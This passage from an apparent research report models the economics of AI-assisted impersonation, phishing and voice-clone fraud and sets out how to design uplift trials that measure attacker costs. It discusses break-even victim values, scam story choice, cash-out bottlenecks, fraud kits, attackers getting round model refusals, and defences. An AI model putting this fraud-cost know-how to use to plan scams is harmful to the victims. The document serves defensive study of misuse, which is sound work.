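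The same reasoning applies to impersonation. Suppose that a tailored attempt takes a person an hour at $15, while software does it for $1. One target in 200 complies, and half of the cash-outs work, so each attempt brings in a four-hundredth of the sum obtainable from the target:

| Sum obtainable | Average takings per attempt | Profit by hand | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0.75 | −$14.25 | −$0.25 |
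| $3,000 | $7.50 | −$7.50 | $6.50 |
| $20,000 | $50 | $35 | $49 |
| $1 million | $2,500 | $2,485 | $2,499 |

The break-even victim value falls from $6,000 to $400. Targeting people who could lose an amount between the two was not worth an hour of a fraudster's time, but it is worth spending a dollar. That range probably includes a great many people. Gallup's median loss was $500 per scam, although that figure measures what fraudsters took, which may be less than the victims had.

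When the prize is $1 million, AI raises an attacker's profits by less than 1%, because automation saves only $14 per attempt. Raising the success rate from one target in 200 to one in 150 would bring in another $833 per attempt. Cheaper calls would have been just as little help to the gang that posed as Le Drian.

High prizes also leave less room for mistakes. With $20,000 at stake, the AI is the better choice if it succeeds at least 72% as often as a person. With $1 million at stake, it has to succeed more than 99% as often. This would explain why scam compounds use ChatGPT to polish messages to new contacts but reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, since by then each remaining victim is worth a lot.

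Carlini and colleagues argue that in cheap attacks, if a model's errors ruin 10% of the attempts, the attacker loses only 10% of the value, which is tolerable when there are always more targets. They also thought it unlikely that the models of early 2025 would help sophisticated groups steal millions from a single victim, partly because the models were worse than expert hackers. That reason has weakened as models have improved, but costs are still a small share of the value of a large theft.

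In their experiments, language models searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords, card numbers and other secrets. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for conventional software, but found about twice as many passwords. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

Software that searches stolen mail could also make impersonation cheaper. Carlini and colleagues did not build such software, but they suggest it could pick out the contacts over whom a victim has authority, imitate the victim's writing style, and generate deepfakes from pictures on the device. The Le Drian gang did this kind of research by hand on its rich targets. If it cost a few dollars per person, a fraudster could afford to research the owner of a small shop.

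### Why fraudsters put off doubters

Many fraudulent emails tell a story that hardly anyone believes. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley offered an explanation in *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a million emails costs next to nothing, but somebody has to correspond with everyone who replies. The fraudster wastes hours on people who reply and later become suspicious. An absurd story deters them from replying, so the replies come mostly from people who are likely to pay.

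Under the profit formula, answering a reply is worthwhile only if the share of repliers who pay exceeds the cost of a conversation divided by the money each payer brings in. Suppose each payer brings in $500 after cash-out. If a conversation costs $20 in labour, more than one replier in 25 has to pay. If software conducts it for 20 cents, the threshold falls to one in 2,500.

Cheap conversation can therefore change which story is best. In this invented example, the fraudster sends the same number of emails with each story:

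| Story | Replies | Payers | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at 20 cents a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $3,000 | $4,980 |
| Plausible | 5,000 | 30 | −$85,000 | $14,000 |

The plausible story is ruinous with human labour, because 4,970 people waste the fraudster's time, but cheap software makes it by far the better choice. If Herley is right, frauds should begin more believably as conversation gets cheaper, and advice to look out for ridiculous stories will protect fewer people.

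The fake IRS callers filtered people similarly, passing only frightened victims to a "senior treasury officer", and the romance-baiting compounds drop sceptical people in the first stage. Both filter because a skilled person's time is expensive. A gang that used AI for the early conversations could afford to keep sceptics for longer.

Squire gives the best current figures on the cost of conversation, from the simulation in which sellers asked for a delivery fee on free furniture. She starts from the same economics, in which the scam is profitable only if the model is very cheap to run, most conversations are with people who will pay, or the fee is high enough to cover the conversations with everyone else. When models played both sides, the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The figure was under half a cent with the four cheapest models and about 13 cents with Claude Opus, which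 buyers paid least often.

At the average of 1.5 cents per conversation, even the smaller delivery fee of $35 covers the model's costs if only one buyer in 2,300 pays. This low threshold matters because the simulated buyers were far more willing to pay than real ones. Squire's most guarded buyers refused to send money to a stranger without some sign that the stranger could be traced, and they paid in 50 of their 300 conversations. If those conversations cost the average amount, each payment from a guarded buyer cost about 9 cents. A scammer who paid human wages might have given up on such buyers, but one using the model would not need to.

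Doubters can still cost the attacker money by reporting the seller, which leads the marketplace to delete the account. Suppose an account costs $5 and lasts for 20 conversations. That adds 25 cents to each conversation, about 17 times what the model costs, and one buyer in 132 now has to pay for the scam to break even. Attackers might then still prefer a story that keeps sceptical people away, to protect their accounts rather than their time.

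### From one attempt to total harm

A fraud that becomes profitable doesn't do much damage until many people attempt it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying four numbers:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the model multiplies these numbers to get total harm, taking logarithms shows how much each contributes to an increase. Suppose that AI doubles the number of attackers, triples the attempts each makes, raises the success rate by half, and lowers the average damage by a fifth. Total harm rises to 7.2 times its original level. On a logarithmic scale, counting increases and decreases alike, the extra attempts account for 45% of the total change, the extra attackers for 29%, the higher success rate for 17%, and the smaller damage, which reduces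 harm, for 9%.

The paper models nine kinds of cybercrime. The closest to impersonation involves a lone amateur with a few days and at most $1,000, who gets into a small company's mailbox by phishing and alters a real invoice so that the customer pays the wrong account. Of the nine, this one had the largest increase in expected harm from the AI of late 2025. The paper attributes this mainly to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients.

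That ranking fits the table of targets, in which cheap attempts matter most for medium-sized sums, but it is weak evidence. Nine human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack. For the others, including the invoice fraud, a language model made the estimates by role-playing five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human experts' figures, by up to 70%. All the estimates start from scores on two hacking tests, neither of which measures how well a system deceives people. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

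The structure is more useful than the numbers because it separates harm from profit. Spending less on callers raises a gang's profit immediately, but harm rises only if the gang uses the savings to make more calls, more people become worth calling, or new attackers join in.

New attackers are the hardest part to estimate. The model multiplies a baseline, so it can't estimate a kind of attack that nobody has attempted, because any multiple of zero is zero. The profit formula does show who could afford to start. An amateur with $1,000 cannot buy the ATHR kit for $4,000 or pay an engineer $16,120, but can easily afford a few months of a commercial voice service and spend some evenings on the work. The amateur would still need a story, a list of people to call and a way to receive the money.

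How many people would take up fraud also depends on their attitude to risk, because the formula gives an average and leaves out the risk of prison. Heiding and colleagues report that Konradt and others simulated phishers' incentives in 2016 and concluded that phishing was generally unprofitable, so only very risk-seeking people would take it up. If that was right, cheaper attempts could bring in many people who had stayed away for financial reasons. The finding may not apply to telephone fraud, where the Indian call centres apparently made good money a decade ago and had no trouble finding staff.

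Callers replaced by AI in fraudulent call centres could use the same software to start small frauds of their own. They know the scripts, and some have had months of training in manipulation. The outcome is even less clear for the many workers in Southeast Asian compounds who are victims of trafficking. Gangs might release them, or might make them use AI tools to defraud more people. No published model includes either possibility.

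### Money mules and other bottlenecks

In all nine scenarios, including the invoice one, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of the increase. The explanations generated by the language model included the risk of attracting the police and a shortage of infrastructure. For impersonation, the most likely shortage is of bank accounts and money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on, as the runners did for the fake IRS callers.

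The profit formula treats every cash-out as independent, which stops being true when accounts run short. Suppose a gang has 50 accounts, each of which can take in about $5,000 before the bank closes it. The gang can collect at most about $250,000, or $2,500 from each of 100 victims. Software that makes ten times as many calls might persuade 1,000 people, but the gang could still collect from only 100. AI would then only reduce the labour needed to find those 100.

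If several gangs automate and all look for accounts at once, mules and their recruiters could charge more, and would then take part of what the gangs save on callers. A gang short of accounts might also use them for fewer, larger payments, which would push it away from the victims who would send only small amounts, and whom cheap calls had just made profitable.

There is little evidence on how often cash-outs fail. In the Le Drian case, banks seem to have stopped about 12 million of the 68 million euros that victims sent, which would mean that the gang cashed out about 80%. In the Crosetto case, investigators blocked all of Massimo Moratti's money. These cases are a poor sample because they are famous and involve rich victims. Better estimates might come from work like Ding and others (2025), who used 200 real cases to simulate how criminals launder fraud proceeds and compare ways for banks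 and police to interrupt the flow. Heiding and colleagues cite that work in the published version of their email study, but their headline profit figures come from the attacker's side of the business.

AI may also ease this bottleneck. Tools such as ProKYC forge the proof of identity needed to open an account. If they became reliable, they would probably increase the harm more than cheaper voice impersonation would, because each extra account would let the gang take money from more of the victims it can already persuade.

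### How defenders change the sums

Defenders can target any term in the formula, and the best choice depends on the size of the fraud. Warnings lower the compliance rate. Figueiredo and colleagues calculate that warnings made each ViKing success up to 2.32 times as expensive, from 50 cents to $1.16, and suggest that this could deter attackers. An increase that small would deter hardly anybody who takes hundreds of dollars from each victim. But the warnings also cut the number of victims by more than half, which is a good reason to give them even if they deter no one.

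Raising the cost of each call works well against frauds that barely make a profit. An ElevenLabs line that earns $2.97 an hour from 33 calls makes about 9 cents a call, so an extra 9 cents per call, for instance from replacing blocked phone numbers more often, would wipe out the profit. The same increase would barely affect a gang that expects thousands of dollars from each target. Delaying or freezing large transfers works much better against such a gang, however good the cloned voice is.

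The risk model leaves out defenders' responses, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) also expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, but think a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this. They found that in 2025 AI was already used at large scale in attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfake fraud, while most AI attacks on software were still confined to research. This shows where criminals adopted AI first, but not how much they gained from it.

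Victims also adapt, even without advice. If 500 gangs each ran a hundred lines around the clock at 33 calls an hour, they would make about 40 million calls a day, enough to ring every American adult once a week. People would stop answering unknown numbers or hang up sooner, and the compliance rate would fall for every gang, including those that use no AI. The estimate that a hundred lines pay for themselves in a few days therefore applies to the first gangs to try it. Later gangs would probably take longer to recover their costs, or never recover them.

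## How to design an uplift study that measures cost

Estimates of an AI caller's profit depend on guesses about how many people pay, how long the system takes to build, and how often phone companies and banks interfere. A well-designed experiment could replace several of those guesses with measurements. It would hold constant the result an attacker needs and measure what different people spend to reach it, with and without AI.

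### Cost at a fixed quality

The main outcome should be the money, hours and prior experience that someone needs to reach a set standard. For phone fraud, the standard could be that 10% of the people who hear the story agree to the request. For a recorded clip, it could be that half of the listeners who know the speaker accept the clip as real.

Attackers can often get better results by spending more, so researchers should also report success at several levels of spending. In this invented example, either a person without AI or an AI system researches and calls each target:

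| Spending per target | Compliance rate, person | Compliance rate, AI |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0% | 8% |
| $10 | 5% | 12% |
| $100 | 15% | 14% |
| $1,000 | 25% | 15% |

Reaching a compliance rate of 12% costs $10 per target with AI and several times as much without it. A study that reported only the highest compliance rates, 25% for the person and 15% for the AI, would miss this difference and could leave readers thinking that AI adds nothing. If every cash-out works, a gang makes the most money by using the AI at $10 per target when targets have $300 to lose, and by using the person at $1,000 per target when they have $20,000 to lose.

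An uplift study should count the hours of participants who fail as well as those who finish. In Mishra and Varshney's phishing experiment, a chatbot cut the novices' average time from about seven hours to three, and only a fifth of those without it finished. If everyone in each group worked for the average time, the chatbot group spent three hours per finished attack and the other group spent 35, nearly 12 times as many.

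Experience is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers could have novices make calls over several days, with and without AI, and record how much practice they need before they succeed as often as a professional. The difference would be the hours of training that a gang no longer has to provide because AI replaces the skill.

### Five groups of impersonators

The design needs two sets of people: impersonators, who prepare and make the calls, and targets, who receive them. Five groups, or arms, would cover the main ways of doing the work:

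- novices with ordinary tools
- novices with AI
- skilled impersonators with ordinary tools
- skilled impersonators with AI
- an automated caller

The skilled impersonators could be security testers who make such calls for a living, like the contestants at DEF CON. Researchers would randomly choose who gets AI within each skill level and randomly assign targets among the five arms.

| Comparison | What it measures |
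|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices without | How much AI helps a newcomer |
| Skilled people with AI and skilled people without | How much AI helps an existing gang |
| Novices with AI and skilled people without | Whether AI can replace talent and training |
| Automated caller and skilled people without AI | Whether software can replace the caller |
| Automated caller and either group of people with AI | What a person still adds |

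Without the arms that combine people and AI, the study would miss the way most criminals seem to use the technology. The trial by Gressel and colleagues had no such arm, and the combined arm in Heiding's email experiment was too small to show whether human checks helped. Researchers can't work out the combined result from the other arms, because in experiments on other kinds of task, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two working alone.

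"Ordinary tools" needs a precise definition, because many of them now include AI. A search engine that answers with an AI summary would give the control group some of the help the study is trying to measure. Blocking AI services on the control group's computers would let researchers measure the effect of AI as a whole. To measure what a newly released system adds, they would need a different control group that uses last year's free tools.

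### Finding the costly stages

A trial can't reproduce every stage of every fraud, so researchers have to choose which stages to test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this for hacking. They borrow the idea from inflation statistics, which track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, which they chose after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then look for the stages that cost attackers most and test how far AI makes those stages cheaper. They propose measuring time, success rate, the skill required and how easily the AI can repeat the task on many targets.

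To find the costly stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. For each stage, an expert estimated the days of work and the direct expenses for a typical Google security expert without AI. The experts gave ranges and rated their own confidence, and a second expert either commented on each case or estimated it separately. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that took at least 10% of the total a bottleneck. Preparing the malicious software or other "weapon" averaged 36% of the cost and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Research on the target averaged 19%, and delivering the attack averaged 8%.

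The same survey would work for impersonation, with fraud investigators, security testers and former scam workers as the experts. It would need a more realistic wage, though, because the wage can decide which stages count as costly. Suppose that the experts gave these estimates for one attempt at a fraud:

| Stage | Work and expenses | Share of cost at $40 an hour | Share of cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
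| Research on the target | 6 hours and $10 | 36% | 12% |
| False identity | 2 hours and $50 | 19% | 28% |
| Conversation | 4 hours and $5 | 24% | 7% |
| Cash-out | 1 hour and $100 | 20% | 53% |

Automating the conversation is well worth it if labour costs $40 an hour, but at $2 an hour the conversation falls below the 10% line and the cash-out makes up more than half of the cost. A study of AI callers that priced labour at a Google salary would therefore exaggerate how much a gang with cheap labour could save.

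A stage can also limit an attacker even if it costs little, for example when bank accounts are in short supply. The survey should also ask how many times an attacker could repeat each stage in a month, and what would run out first.

The weakest part of the DeepMind work is the step from test results to costs. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 hacking puzzles, and it solved 11. They chart the potential savings at each stage of an attack, but they inferred those savings from how often the model solved the puzzles. They did not time people doing the same work with and without the model, as a trial with human impersonators would.

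### What AI adds to existing methods

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, focus on marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what people can already do. Their subject is open-weight models, but their six steps apply to any tool:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the technology.
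3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including one on voice cloning. That study contained "minimal direct comparison" with closed models or with other technologies that could serve the same purpose, and little discussion of how well existing defences worked.

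That finding comes from a single 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone, so it can't show the state of the whole field in 2024 or now. But the gap has only partly closed. Arisoy and colleagues compared face swaps with real look-alikes, and the 2024 DEF CON contest set AI callers against human ones, but most voice-cloning studies still have no human impersonator as a baseline.

In the five-arm trial, the arms without AI measure the existing risk, and the difference between them and the AI arms is the evidence for step 4. Steps 3 and 5 require targets who have some defence, and most experiments don't include such targets.

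Kapoor and colleagues also criticise a study of disinformation for counting only the cost of writing it. They argue that distributing it, which involves maintaining user accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs more. Fraudsters similarly have to replace blocked phone numbers and accounts, and a study that measures only the cost of the conversation would leave out that expense.

### Keeping the accounts

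A cost study needs to count everything an attacker would pay for. The ledger below is for an invented campaign in which an automated caller holds 1,000 two-minute conversations. The speech price is ElevenLabs' 8 cents a minute, and the phone charge of 3 cents a conversation comes from the ViKing experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues. In that experiment, tests and faulty calls added 30% to the bill for the calls that worked, so the ledger adds the same share. The other amounts are guesses.

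| Cost | Amount | Where researchers can get the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speech service | $160 | Price lists and usage records |
| Phone line | $30 | Price lists and usage records |
| Tests and faulty calls | $57 | Laboratory |
| Set-up, 10 hours at $20 | $200 | Hours from the laboratory, wages from court records or job adverts |
| Supervision, 5 hours at $20 | $100 | Hours from the laboratory, wages from court records or job adverts |
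| Calls that nobody answers | $40 | Phone companies |
| Replacing blocked phone numbers | $60 | Phone companies and police |
| Replacing blocked accounts | $120 | AI companies, criminal markets and police |
| Total | $767 | |

If ten people pay, the speech service costs $16 per payer. Adding the other costs that can be measured in a laboratory or taken from a price list brings this to $54.70, and the full ledger brings it to $76.70. The ledger leaves out the cost of the list of people to call and of the cash-out, including the share that money mules keep. Those figures have to come from court cases, seized records and banks.

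A laboratory study can measure working hours well but blocked accounts badly. Researchers have permission to make their calls, so nobody pursues them, and they may have an arrangement with the AI company that a criminal wouldn't have. Where field data are missing, the study should report the cost per success for both a low and a high guess at the cost of replacing accounts. If replacing the accounts cost ten times as much, each payer in the example would cost $184.70, and the price of speech would be a very small part of that.

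Set-up is a fixed cost, so the study should list it separately and give the number of calls it covers. If participants had free help, such as from an expert who got them past a problem, the study should count the expert's time as a cost too.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose that the automated caller gets a compliance rate of 16.5%, the overall rate in the survey by Heiding and colleagues, and that a human caller gets 12%. To tell the two apart, the number of targets in each arm has to be about

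n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second comes to 0.243, and the squared difference is 0.002025. The answer is about 940 people per arm, or 4,700 for all five arms.

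*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early studies in a young field set precedents. That raises the sample size to about 1,600 per arm and 8,000 in total. But in a study of fraud, missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm, and the same money might be better spent on a second study with different stories and callers.

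Finding out whether AI helps novices more than it helps skilled people takes an even bigger study. By the guidelines' estimate, testing for such an interaction requires about four times the sample of a simple comparison. If AI raised the novices' compliance rate by 4.5 percentage points more than the skilled people's, the study would need about 1,900 targets in each of the four arms with human callers, or more than 7,500 in all.

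The study needs enough callers as well as enough targets. If one gifted novice made all 940 calls in an arm, the study would measure that person's talent. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls each person makes and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between callers. With 20 calls each and a ρ of 0.05, an arm needs about 1,840 calls by 92 callers. With 100 calls each, it needs about 5,600 calls by 56 callers.

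Few uplift studies are close to this size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of how much AI helps people, mostly in biology, software and security. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A study of the median size, with 55 people in each of two arms, could reliably detect a rise from 12% only if the new rate reached about 34%.

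Differences in cost are easier to measure than differences in persuasion because they are probably much larger. The error in an estimate of cost per success depends mainly on the number of successes. With 25 successes, the estimate is usually within about 40% of the true cost, which is good enough to detect a tenfold saving. Reaching 25 successes takes about 150 calls per arm at a compliance rate of 16.5%, but 2,500 if only one call in 100 succeeds, as is more likely in a real fraud. A sensible plan would be to size the first study to measure cost and pay for 940 people per arm only if the costs are similar.

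### Lessons from biology trials

Biologists and AI researchers have the most experience with trials of how AI might help people do harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the others also had leading models from three companies. AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of the tasks. But with about 76 people in each arm, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 20% to 35%, for example, would have required about 135 people per arm.

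All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to a group. A fraud study should do the same, since otherwise a poor result might only mean that people didn't know how to use the tools. The biology participants could read online forums but not post questions, which stopped the control group from asking human experts for help.

Impersonators in a cost study should use each tool as the company sells it, with an open-weight model as the alternative, and log every refusal. A fraudster who uses a commercial service has to get round refusals and replace banned accounts, and both are part of the cost. The biology trial ran its models without the companies' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. That suits a study of what the models can do, but it would leave out part of what a fraudster spends.

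An uplift study can't show an advantage from AI if the control group can do the task without it. In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten staff members with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Several of those who failed succeeded on a second attempt, after advice from an expert, and Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. A fraud trial would have the same problem if the request were so harmless that most people agreed to it whoever called.

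Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. A novice who couldn't produce a usable voice clip would receive a standard clip and go on to the call. The study could then show whether AI mainly helps with research, the clip or the conversation. They also argue that such studies should aim for rich descriptions and give up on statistical significance. That makes sense when each participant needs three days in a laboratory, but it makes much less sense when researchers can make thousands of short calls and count who agrees.

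Blinding, or keeping people unaware of which arm they are in, is harder for the impersonators than for the targets, because only the impersonators know whether they have AI help. They may try harder because they have an exciting new tool, or less hard because they lack one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a trial of AI help in reproducing research results, had only five participants, all co-authors of the paper. It acknowledges that this could bias the outcome, and it published detailed logs of each session in response. A fraud study could go further by paying every impersonator the same bonus for each success, recording time spent, and having someone who doesn't know which arm a call belongs to decide whether it succeeded.

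Some people in the control group will use AI anyway, on their own phones. The guidelines recommend monitoring this and comparing the groups as originally assigned. Dropping the people who broke the rules would leave groups that differ in more than their access to AI.

### Consent and deception

Targets don't behave naturally if they expect a fraud, as the warnings in the ViKing experiment showed. But calling people without their consent upsets some of them, and complaints interrupted the study by Tu and colleagues.

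A compromise is to ask for consent early and in general terms. People could join a two-month study of everyday phone calls and agree that actors or computers may call them, that the researchers will record these calls, and that they won't learn the full purpose until the end. The guidelines require that an ethics board approve any deception and that participants get an explanation afterwards. The researchers should mix the fraudulent calls with many harmless ones, so that getting a call doesn't reveal a test.

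Putting a small amount of real money at stake would make the results more believable. Each target could receive $20 in a study account, to keep unless a caller talks them into transferring it. This measures what people do, which matters because people often go along with scam calls even while they express suspicion, as Bhatti and colleagues note. It also limits each target's loss to $20. But with so little at stake, the study would reveal little about how people guard their savings.

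Some frauds are too cruel to imitate in a study. For example, a caller who pretends to be a participant's injured daughter could do real harm in minutes, even if the researchers explain afterwards. Researchers would also need the relative's consent to clone their voice, and would have to delete the clone after the study. Ethical trials will therefore leave out some of the most effective stories and probably understate what criminals can achieve with voice cloning.

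The impersonators create a different risk, since the study teaches novices to deceive people. Researchers should screen them, keep the tools on the researchers' own computers and hold back working scripts. That conflicts with the guidelines' advice to publish all prompts and materials. A reasonable solution is to publish the prices, hours and results and let a few outside reviewers inspect the rest. But secrecy keeps other researchers from learning from a study's mistakes, and three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

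### Testing the call-back rule

Hanging up and ringing back on a number the target already knows is a cheap defence that can matter more than the quality of the fake. Many organisations tell staff to do this, and families can do the same. The trial should teach this rule to half of the targets in every arm and have them practise it, without telling them when a fraud might come.

If the call-back rule works equally well against all callers, AI mainly affects people who have no such rule. If it works less well against a cloned voice, perhaps because people feel rude ringing back someone they recognise, cloning adds a danger that ordinary warnings don't cover. Testing the rule's basic effect requires a fairly small study. About 250 people in each group are enough to detect whether the rule halves compliance with the caller's request from 16.5%.

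*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) used a similar design to test software that warns people about scams. One group followed a simulated call from a fake prosecutor without alerts, while two other groups got AI alerts. Participants watched a video and answered questions, such as whether they believed the call was a scam. A live version would show whether people actually hang up, which is hard to do when frightened.

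The harmless calls are useful here too, because they can show whether a rule does harm by making people hang up on their real bank. Comparing them with the fraudulent calls also avoids judging a voice by friendly speech alone. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the survey by Heiding and colleagues, reports that ratings of the callers fell on every measure when the content changed from harmless to fraudulent.

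### Repeating the study as prices fall

A cost estimate for AI goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's price for live conversation fell by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2026. If researchers record minutes of speech, hours of work and numbers of accounts as well as dollars, anyone can correct for much of this change by multiplying those quantities by new prices, without making new calls. In the invented campaign, a two-thirds cut in the price of speech lowers the total cost per payer only from $76.70 to about $63, because most of the money is spent on other things.

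Testing a better model requires new calls. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the whole study. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested keeping versioned snapshots, though companies retire old models. Open-weight models are easier to preserve, so researchers could include the same one in every repeat of the study for comparison.

Müller and Choong found that listeners became more suspicious of all speech between 2021 and 2026. If a new AI caller did worse than last year's, the software might be worse or people might have become more careful. A small group of human callers in every repeat, reading the same stories, would help separate these explanations. The automated arm is cheap to run again each year. The full set of human arms could wait until a new system changes the result by a large amount.

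### When a result should prompt action

Researchers and the organisations that would use the results should agree on thresholds before they see the data. Otherwise any result can seem too uncertain to act on. Each threshold should be tied to something that somebody can do:

| Result | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Novices with AI match skilled people without it after a day's practice | Voice-cloning companies check consent and identity before they sell a clone |
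| The cost per successful theft falls below the sum that a typical victim loses | Phone companies and banks act against small, frequent frauds as well as large ones |
| Cloned voices defeat the call-back rule | Banks and employers add a check that doesn't depend on the voice |

In the invented campaign, if half of the payments never reached the attacker, each successful theft would cost $153. Gallup's median loss was $500, so the campaign would have crossed the second threshold. The response should also depend on how much harm it would do if the estimate were wrong. Free advice to call back needs little evidence, but a rule that delays everyone's bank transfers needs much more. For such a rule, it makes sense to ask whether even the low end of the estimated effect would justify it.

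Tests of the capability ceiling are useful before all this as an early warning. They are easy to repeat and don't require deceiving anybody. In October 2024, Fang and colleagues showed that an automated caller could obtain a login code and use it to move money. Eighteen months later, criminals were selling ATHR, the kit whose automated voice asks for such codes. One case doesn't prove that ceiling tests predict crime, but anyone who took the 2024 result seriously would have had time to prepare.

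A ceiling test can also save the cost of a trial. If a system can't hold a convincing conversation even with expert operators and a generous budget, its price per call doesn't matter yet. A failure is informative only if the testers tried hard to make the system succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, allowed their model 30 commands per puzzle, and a patient attacker might allow many more. Once a system does about as well as an ordinary human caller, at any price, researchers should start recruiting for the trial, because planning and running one can take months and the price may fall substantially in that time.
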